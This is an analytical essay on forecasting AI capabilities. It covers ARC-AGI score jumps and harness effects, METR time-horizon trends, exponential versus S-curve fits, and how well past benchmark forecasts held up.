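In November 2024 the press began to report that language models were running into trouble more widely. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. (Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.)

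About six weeks after the first of these reports, OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize tested it on 100 private puzzles, and it scored 75.7 percent with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. Each attempt used roughly 56,000 tokens. The lower setting cost about $27 per puzzle and the higher one $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. The higher setting used 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong.

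The costs are rough estimates because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3 and ARC Prize later changed its assumptions. For one run on 400 public puzzles, Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives a cost that works out to $17 per puzzle. ARC Prize's page now gives $167 per puzzle for the same run.

OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. The training is unlikely to explain most of the jump in scores from 5 percent to 75.7 percent in about seven months, because the test puzzles had their own rules. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested.

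### Training models to reason

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems at length before answering. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its own chain of reasoning for a problem whose answer the developers can check. When the answer is right, training makes the choices that led to it more likely. After many rounds of this, models become better at checking their work and at abandoning an approach that is failing.

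The other change was that o3 used far more computation while answering. Suppose a single attempt has a chance *q* of being right. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is about 6 percent for 6 attempts and more than 99.9 percent for 1,024. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. In ARC-AGI this is often possible, because a wrong rule will usually fail on at least one of the example pairs. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning and used a second model to judge them, but OpenAI had not published the method.

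Scores from earlier models could not have shown how much these changes would help. As a simple model, suppose the score *y* depends on training compute *C* and on answering compute *A*:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* × ln *C* + *c* × ln *A*.

From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, models answered almost immediately, so *A* hardly changed. The last term was then a constant, and nobody could separate it from *a*. Every value of *c* fits such data equally well, including zero and values large enough to produce o3's result. Collecting more data of the same kind, or measuring it more accurately, would not have helped.

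A straight line through GPT-3's 0 percent in 2020 and the 5 percent reached in 2024 gets to o3's 75.7 percent in about 2080. An S-curve gets there sooner, but it has to start above zero. GPT-3's measured score of zero is compatible with a true ability of 0.5 percent, which puts the date at 2031, and with 0.1 percent, which puts it at 2028.

o3's result doesn't contradict the November reports, which were mostly about pre-training. Chollet himself wrote that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to o3's scores. But anyone who had concluded from the reports that AI progress was about to slow down would have been wrong on this test before the end of the year.

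Some warning came from outside the earlier trend in scores. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and it did much better on the puzzles than GPT-4o. In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted that his laboratory was working on something similar. A forecaster who followed such research could have given a new method a fair chance of working, but had little basis for predicting a score or a date.

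### Two more versions

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30 percent on it. He was right, but scores were far lower than that, and the best in May 2025 was 3.0 percent. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle, and 54 percent for a system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle. In February 2026, the best score reached 84.6 percent.

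Poetiq's system used what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop, in which the software proposes a solution, gets feedback, revises the solution and repeats. Entries in the yearly contest, which allows far less computing power, lagged behind the commercial models. The winner scored 24 percent in 2025 at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 percent in 2026.

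ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on getting through the levels and on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person. People can solve every game, but the best AI model scored 0.50 percent at launch. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent by July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

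The test's designers had expected that AI systems might learn to finish the games but would need many more actions than people. Instead, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has understood a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. In one set of conditions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

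These two climbs are weaker evidence about new methods than the first. Reasoning models already existed when ARC-AGI-2 came out, and at least part of the rise came from improving them. ARC Prize also designs each version to be easy for people and hard for current AI systems, so the first scores are close to zero. The flat starts on all three versions therefore partly reflect how the foundation chooses its puzzles.

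Progress on past versions of ARC-AGI may still be a better guide to the next version than its own first scores. On all three past versions, the leading score rose from 5 percent or less to more than 60 percent within nine months, if the count for the first version starts with GPT-4o. If it starts with GPT-3, the rise on that version took more than four years. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas. That may be different enough from what the earlier versions tested to make those three cases a poor basis for a forecast.

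### One model, two scores

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations.

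| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3 percent | 100 percent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 percent | 97.5 percent |

The later results come from Faisal, who also reports that the best score on the standard harness as of early December was 81.2 percent, by Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose someone had asked in July whether any model would pass 90 percent by the end of November. A model had done so on the Provider Adapter by early September, but none had on the standard harness by early December. A forecaster who understood AI progress perfectly could still have answered incorrectly by assuming the wrong harness.

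The gap between the two scores in the table ranges from 30 to 48 points, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. The harness also changes how much the amount of reasoning appears to matter. Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning it did, but with the adapter it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also create an apparent jump. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which the improvement was 55 points rather than 92.

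A capability curve can also rise without a new model. In July 2026 OpenAI turned on two memory settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder puts the new score at 38.3 percent. A third of that is about 13 percent, so OpenAI's starting score was probably measured under different conditions from ARC Prize's 7.8 percent. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every user has them and nobody developed them for the test.

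The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter is closer to what a customer can get from a model. Forecasters have to specify which harness they mean, and those predicting what AI systems will do in practice also have to allow for improvements in the software around a finished model.

### How separate jumps can add up to a steady trend

If new methods can change the trend on a test, it is surprising that broad measures of AI progress are so smooth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered this puzzle after the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Machine learning seems to have had few major advances, so he would have expected each one to cause a spike, but progress in many areas has been fairly consistent from year to year. He offered several possible explanations but did not claim to have settled the question.

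Like an aeroplane, an AI system may have many parts that different people improve at the same time. Greenblatt doubted that this holds for the models themselves, which are fairly uniform. It is a better description of the chips and software used to train them. If compute is what limits AI, steady improvement in those chips and software could make AI progress steady too.

There may also be many small discoveries rather than a few large ones. Chance variations would then largely cancel, as they do among the molecules in Kurzweil's gas. If the discoveries are independent and about equally valuable, their total value varies from year to year by about 10 percent when there are a hundred a year and by 50 percent when there are four. A commenter found this the most convincing explanation and added, much as Christiano had argued, that big discoveries tend to come early in a field. Reasoning models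 fit this view poorly, because they arrived when the field was already large and rich.

Greenblatt's other suggestions are harder to test. Progress might depend on how much researchers know, which could grow steadily even while they are stuck on a particular problem. Or some unknown cause might make progress smooth in many fields.

Large advances can also produce a smooth trend if they overlap. Suppose new methods arrive at equal intervals, and each adds an S-curve of the same size to the logarithm of some measure. The longer each method takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual gain, the smoother the total is.

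| Time a method takes to deliver its gain | Slowest growth, compared with average | Fastest growth, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the interval between methods | 99.5 percent | 100.5 percent |
| Equal to the interval | 80 percent | 120 percent |
| Half the interval | 21 percent | 220 percent |

In the first case, nobody could pick out the separate methods in the total. In the last, a forecaster would see long lulls and sudden bursts, even though the average over many years would be the same.

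ARC-AGI may have jumped while broader measures did not because it tests one kind of puzzle, on which reasoning models raised scores sharply within months. Broader measures average hundreds of tasks, and a new method improves these at different times as developers apply it to programming, then to science or office work. The method's S-curve in the average is therefore spread over a much longer period.

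### How long the flat stretches last

The calculation assumed that new methods arrive on schedule, and there is no obvious reason why they should. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves has the same weakness. In an online discussion, one critic asked why each development should arrive at exactly the right time to keep the overall curve exponential. If methods arrive at random, once every two years on average, 14 percent of the gaps between them will last more than four years and 5 percent more than six. Forecasters won't be able to tell from the curve when a long gap has begun.

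The history of AI includes such gaps. The critic cited the AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed, which Wikipedia dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Another participant replied that a graph of chess programs' strength shows no sign of these winters. Both may be right, because funders can be disappointed with a field while its performance on one measure keeps improving.

Defenders of trend lines point out that people who predict a bottleneck are often right that a method will stall but wrong that overall progress will, because another method takes over. The slowdown reports of 2024 fit that description. But the remembered successes are partly a selected sample, since trends that new methods kept going, like the falling price of transistors, are still famous, while others faded. The growth rate of the world's population, for example, peaked about 60 years ago and has not returned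 to that level.

Plateaus in AI may now be short, because laboratories have the money and staff to look for alternatives when a method stops producing gains. That depends on continued funding. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned that investors might pull back if profits did not appear, which would lengthen a plateau. He also expected unusually fast progress after a plateau, because chips would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime. If a given budget buys 40 percent more compute each year, the next method would start with almost four times as much compute after a four-year plateau. The measure might then return to its old trend line within a year or two, and a forecaster who had come to expect the plateau to continue would miss the recovery.

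## METR's time horizons: exponential or S-shaped growth

ARC-AGI scores cannot pass 100 percent, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

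METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and people who expect rapid progress often cite the chart of this growth. Critics reply that the chart may show only the early part of an S-curve.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, describes the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, the curve is

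*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

The left side is the odds of success. The odds are even when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1, the model would complete 94 percent of 15-minute tasks, 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. At the 80 percent horizon, the odds are four to one, so its length is *h*/4^(1/*β*), or a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if *β* is 1.

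METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Its original study used 170 tasks, ranging from small steps in software engineering to machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. The line explained 98 percent of the variation in the log horizon. That is weaker evidence for exponential growth than it sounds, because choosing the best models from each period almost guarantees a rising series, and several kinds of rising curve can lie close to a straight line.

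### One year ahead at two growth rates

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version with more long tasks. The first four values below come from that version. METR corrected its method in March, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent.

| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
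| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The uncertainty in METR's time horizon estimates is large. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) put the upper end of the confidence interval at about 12 hours, or 2.3 times the estimate. With the earlier set of tasks, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate.

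METR had originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the revised data it doubled every 131 days if the line starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. After one year, a horizon of 5.3 hours that doubles every *T* days becomes

5.3 × 2^(365/*T*) hours.

That is about 18 hours if *T* is 207 days (close to the original seven months), 37 hours if it is 131 days, and about 90 hours if it is 89 days. So even a forecaster who is sure growth will stay exponential has a fivefold range for the next year, depending on how much past data they include. Under the error formula for technology costs, a longer record gives smaller forecast errors, but only if the underlying growth rate has not changed.

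Epoch AI's Capabilities Index supports the view that the rate of progress did change. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The faster growth has continued. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

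*The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports that five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80 percent horizon among the models METR tested. By this rule, fifteen points a year would mean a doubling every four months, and the earlier rate of about eight points a year would mean a doubling every seven or eight months. Both are close to METR's figures. The agreement is only partly independent evidence, because the rule comes from METR's own sample and both measures rely heavily on tests that a computer can mark.

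### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Suppose two measures both start at 1 with an initial growth rate of 1, and follow the logistic curve

*y* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × e^(−*t*)),

where one has a ceiling *K* of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 7 | 92 | 523 | 1,097 |

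At time 2 the two S-curves differ by about 5 percent, which is too little to detect with measurements accurate only to within 10 percent. By time 7 one is nearly six times as high as the other. At its inflection point, an S-curve is still half as high as the matching exponential. That factor of two is smaller than the gap between METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and the upper end of its interval, so one model's result could not show whether an inflection point had already arrived.

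A forecaster might instead look for a falling growth rate. On a logistic curve, the growth rate *g* declines from its initial value *r* as

*g* = *r* × (1 − *y*/*K*), so that *K* = *y* / (1 − *g*/*r*).

On a logistic curve, if growth has slowed to 90 percent of its initial rate, the ceiling is ten times the present level. If the true figure could be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent, the ceiling could be as low as five times the present level, or there could be no ceiling. METR's estimates of the growth rate differ by much more than that, depending on the starting year. The rate has also risen since 2024, whereas on a single logistic curve it can only fall, so a plain S-curve fits the whole record poorly. However, a new method with its own S-curve could raise the growth rate for a time.

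Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found the same problem in epidemics, where researchers understand the causes of growth much better than in AI. They modelled the spread of COVID-19 in Spain, with people able to enter and leave confinement. Their model closely matched the daily counts up to 29 March 2020, but its 95 percent range for the following weeks included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Confinement stopped the spread in only 26 percent of the trajectories compatible with the data and slowed it in the rest. The real peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the rules.

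The model has a threshold, so a small difference in rates can determine whether the epidemic keeps growing or dies out. In one example, 6.2 percent of susceptible people enter confinement each day and 0.7 percent of those confined leave it. Infections double every 1.7 days at first and about every 31 days later on, so the curve bends sharply but growth remains exponential. If only 0.3 percent left each day, the epidemic would die out. That difference is too small to detect from the rising part of the curve.

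Even when Castro and colleagues generated error-free observations from their own equations, the possible trajectories spread out quickly, and adding more observations did not always narrow the range. They concluded that forecasters can give only probabilities for the different outcomes.

Their result does not apply exactly to AI, because their model is not a plain logistic curve. The difference matters when fitting a logistic curve, which has a ceiling by definition. Any slowdown must then be an approach to that ceiling, so the curve cannot represent a change from fast to slower exponential growth.

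### An inflection point in June 2025

METR considered an S-curve in an appendix to its original study and reported that the inflection point would lie far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The two teams fitted the same kind of curve to overlapping data but disagreed about whether the inflection point had passed.

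On METR's revised figures, the longest time horizon of any model was about one hour in February 2025 and 3.6 hours in August. If the inflection point was in June, and it marks half the ceiling, then the ceiling is between about two and seven hours. Ge and colleagues dated their preprint 9 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was then measured at about 12 hours.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group fitted its curve. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. Measured in minutes, overestimating GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon by a factor of two adds about 12 to the total squared error, while missing a two-hour horizon by 10 percent adds 144. The newest few models therefore determine almost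 the whole curve.

Ge and colleagues reported a much lower average squared error for their S-curve (27) than for METR's exponential (340), equivalent to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They also tried a product of two exponentials, which had an error of 2,875. METR's exponential is a special case of that model, so the model would have fit at least as well if both had been fitted by the same standard. The errors therefore partly reflect what each fitting procedure minimized. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that they judged each curve on the data used to fit it.

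Their other model is more plausible. It calculates an AI's time horizon as the product of a base ability, from pre-training, and a reasoning ability, from the later training that began with OpenAI's o1. Each ability follows its own S-curve. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Unlike a single S-curve, this model allows growth to speed up when the second ability arrives. It also makes explicit the main assumption that no further advance of similar size will follow.

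They said they wanted only "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they called continued exponential improvement plausible. The wide range of curves that fit METR's data supports both points. A later version, presented as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The evidence supports that claim less well, because data that fit both exponential and S-shaped curves cannot rule out exponential growth.

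Claude Opus 4.6 also beat the older exponential. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the new model had covered much of that distance by February. It came two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was estimated at 5.3 hours. Over that period, the horizon would have grown to about 7 hours at the slower doubling time and to between 9 and 10 hours at the faster one. Since Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could have been as high as 12 hours, the comparison is strong evidence against a ceiling below seven hours but much weaker evidence about which exponential is right.

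### How long a trend should last

Scott Alexander used this episode as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 reply to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve (a sigmoid). He agrees that growth eventually levels off, as airspeed records did at about 3,500 kilometres an hour after rising through several generations of engines. But he objects that people tend to place the turning point at whatever moment they are making the forecast.

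Alexander's two other examples are birth rates and solar power. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in various countries were about to level off, but they kept falling at much the same pace. The yearly World Energy Outlook repeatedly forecast that the amount of solar power added each year would stop growing, even as it continued to rise. The solar forecasters made much the same mistake as the energy modellers whose cost projections were too cautious. The examples show that the mistake is common, but Alexander chose them as the worst cases, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail.

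He thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand its causes. For an epidemic, these include how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the causes should use Lindy's law, under which a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Such a person would expect a geyser to erupt again within the hour if it last erupted ten minutes ago, but not if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

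The law follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. The chance that a trend of age *A* lasts at least another *x* years is then

*A* / (*A* + *x*).

Alexander dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes *A* about seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent, and the median time remaining is another seven years. (The "average" in the law has to be a median, because the mean of this distribution is infinite.)

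Applying the law requires choosing when the trend began, and the law gives no rule for doing so. Alexander says that the relevant age is the time since the last change, but both METR's data and Epoch's index seem to show a change in 2024. If the current trend was two years old when he wrote, the law implies a 50 percent chance that it would end within another two years.

People also write about a trend when it has become famous, which takes time, or when it seems to be in trouble. Either habit violates the formula's assumption that people look at trends at random moments. The law also doesn't predict whether growth will slow down or speed up when the trend ends.

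How much longer an exponential trend lasts probably depends on more than its age. If the horizon doubles every four months, seven more years would bring 21 doublings and turn a 12-hour horizon into more than 12,000 years of full-time work. A forecaster may reasonably give that less than an even chance, because it would require enormous increases in chips, electricity or research efficiency. Alexander would probably accept this, as he recommends the law only to people who have no model of the causes. He adds that forecasters who do model them expect that developers can keep scaling up AI at the current rate for a few more years.

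An exponential can still be a good approximation over a limited period, but anyone using it should say how far ahead they trust it. METR's exponential and the two-part S-curve gave similar forecasts for the first few months and diverged only later, so in this case time horizons were easier to predict a few months ahead than several years ahead.

### Too few long tasks

The newest horizons should be the most useful for detecting a bend in the curve, but they are also the least certain. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the revised set had only 31 longer tasks, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. If those estimates are 50 percent too high, horizons in that range will be too high by about as much.

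Thirty-one tasks give a rough measurement even if all the lengths are right. Suppose a model has an even chance of completing each one. The share it completes has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 31) = 0.09.

Two standard deviations above one half is 68 percent, or odds of about 2.1 to 1. With *β* at 1, the estimated horizon would be too high by a factor of 2.1, close to METR's factor of 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. The error is larger if the tasks are so similar that a model tends to pass or fail several together.

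The estimate becomes worse once a model can do most of the tasks, because the length at which it would succeed 50 percent of the time is then beyond the longest task. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of 16-hour tasks and METR has no longer tasks to give it. The estimated horizon then depends on *β*, which sets how fast success is assumed to fall as tasks get longer. It is 40 hours if *β* is 1.5, 64 hours if *β* is 1, and 116 hours if *β* is 0.7. METR therefore gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It also described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

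METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. Over that time, a 5.3-hour horizon would have grown to about 14 hours with a 207-day doubling time, and to about 48 hours with an 89-day doubling time. A 40-hour work week is much closer to the faster forecast.

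If that figure is right, growth had not begun to flatten by the autumn, contrary to the two-part S-curve forecast. But the tasks have changed, the figure is approximate, and the two forecasts diverged only a few months ago, so the error could still hide an inflection point in the summer of 2026.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside the laboratories

Naam accepts that horizons may be growing exponentially on METR's benchmark, but he argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmark greatly overstates what AI systems can do in actual research. He compares it with records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind of how often their agents (models that can use tools and take many steps on their own) completed tasks staff gave them. He estimates that the horizon for real work, at 80 percent success, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's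 data are 33 times as long for OpenAI, or almost nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google.

Naam's figure for OpenAI is already higher than the company's own, because he allowed for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He also notes that METR's times come from people with general programming skill, while a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten would account for about two thirds of the gap at OpenAI. The rest may arise because METR's earlier tasks had clear goals and results a computer could check, while researchers often give vague instructions and work with code that nobody has cleaned up for a test.

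A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling the laboratories would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80 percent horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that this depends on the chosen success rate. The estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose as follows.

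| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

METR's logistic formula can turn these shares into rough horizons, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the length of its tasks. The 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

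The two horizons grow at such different speeds because *β* falls from 1.0 to 0.66, which means that agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones. This calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80 percent figures are less reliable because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Still, they are consistent with Naam's estimate and suggest that he is right about slow progress in dependability, while the 50 percent horizon in real work has kept growing quickly. Which horizon matters more depends on how much time and money it takes to check an agent's work and try again.

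OpenAI warned that part of the improvement shown in its records may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Those changes could also hide improvement if researchers give better agents harder work. METR gives every model the same tasks, which makes its trend easier to interpret even if its tasks are less realistic. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

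METR shares some of Naam's concern. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned in its November report on Anthropic that the company's capability index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real gains. In an update later that month, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. Models had to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people, and design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use.

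Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Reinforcement learning has quickly improved models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm. It is still unknown how far the measured growth extends to such work. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, so there is not yet a growth rate to extrapolate for test design.

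## Forecasts of test scores and time horizons, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict AI test scores or time horizons. Many of the results are now known, and most of the forecasts were too low. Predictions about AI's effects on jobs and industries have been wrong in both directions, and some of the most famous were much too optimistic.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on the prediction platform Hypermind. Participants predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU, the 57-subject test, and MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had published. The best model at the time scored 6.9 percent on MATH.

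| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 percent | 50.3 percent |
| MMLU | 57.1 percent | 67.5 percent |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4 percent | 66.6 percent |

The participants gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central estimates. Both the MATH and the MMLU results fell outside the 90 percent ranges. With four such ranges, well-calibrated forecasters would have about a 5 percent chance of two or more misses. That figure assumes the results are independent, but a better language model tends to raise both scores. Hypermind also limited how wide a range people could enter.

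The MATH result depended heavily on the date. Google published its model Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent, on the day the question closed. Until then the best score was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. It would not have stayed too high for long. The forecasters expected about 52 percent in 2025, and Minerva nearly reached that three years early. The best score by the end of 2024 was 94.8 percent, according to the Metaculus question written by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*

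Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result for June 2023, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Steinhardt points out that this is only two results. The scores also depended on the rules, as they did with ARC-AGI's harnesses. GPT-4 soon reached 84.3 percent on MATH with a tool for running code, but the forecasting question had ruled out calculators.

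A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities the participants assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
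|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Olympiad gold-medal level by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the outcomes shared one cause, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, the lowest probability they gave any single outcome. The second figure is closer to the truth, because the same advances in language models raised all these scores. The superforecasters were clearly too cautious, but the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

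The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled so far, which also covered energy and weapons. Individuals in either group did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which such a rule predicts well.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

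At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 responses with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. RE-Bench scores are on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80 percent ranges containing the result |
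|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent | 87 percent |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent | 70 percent |
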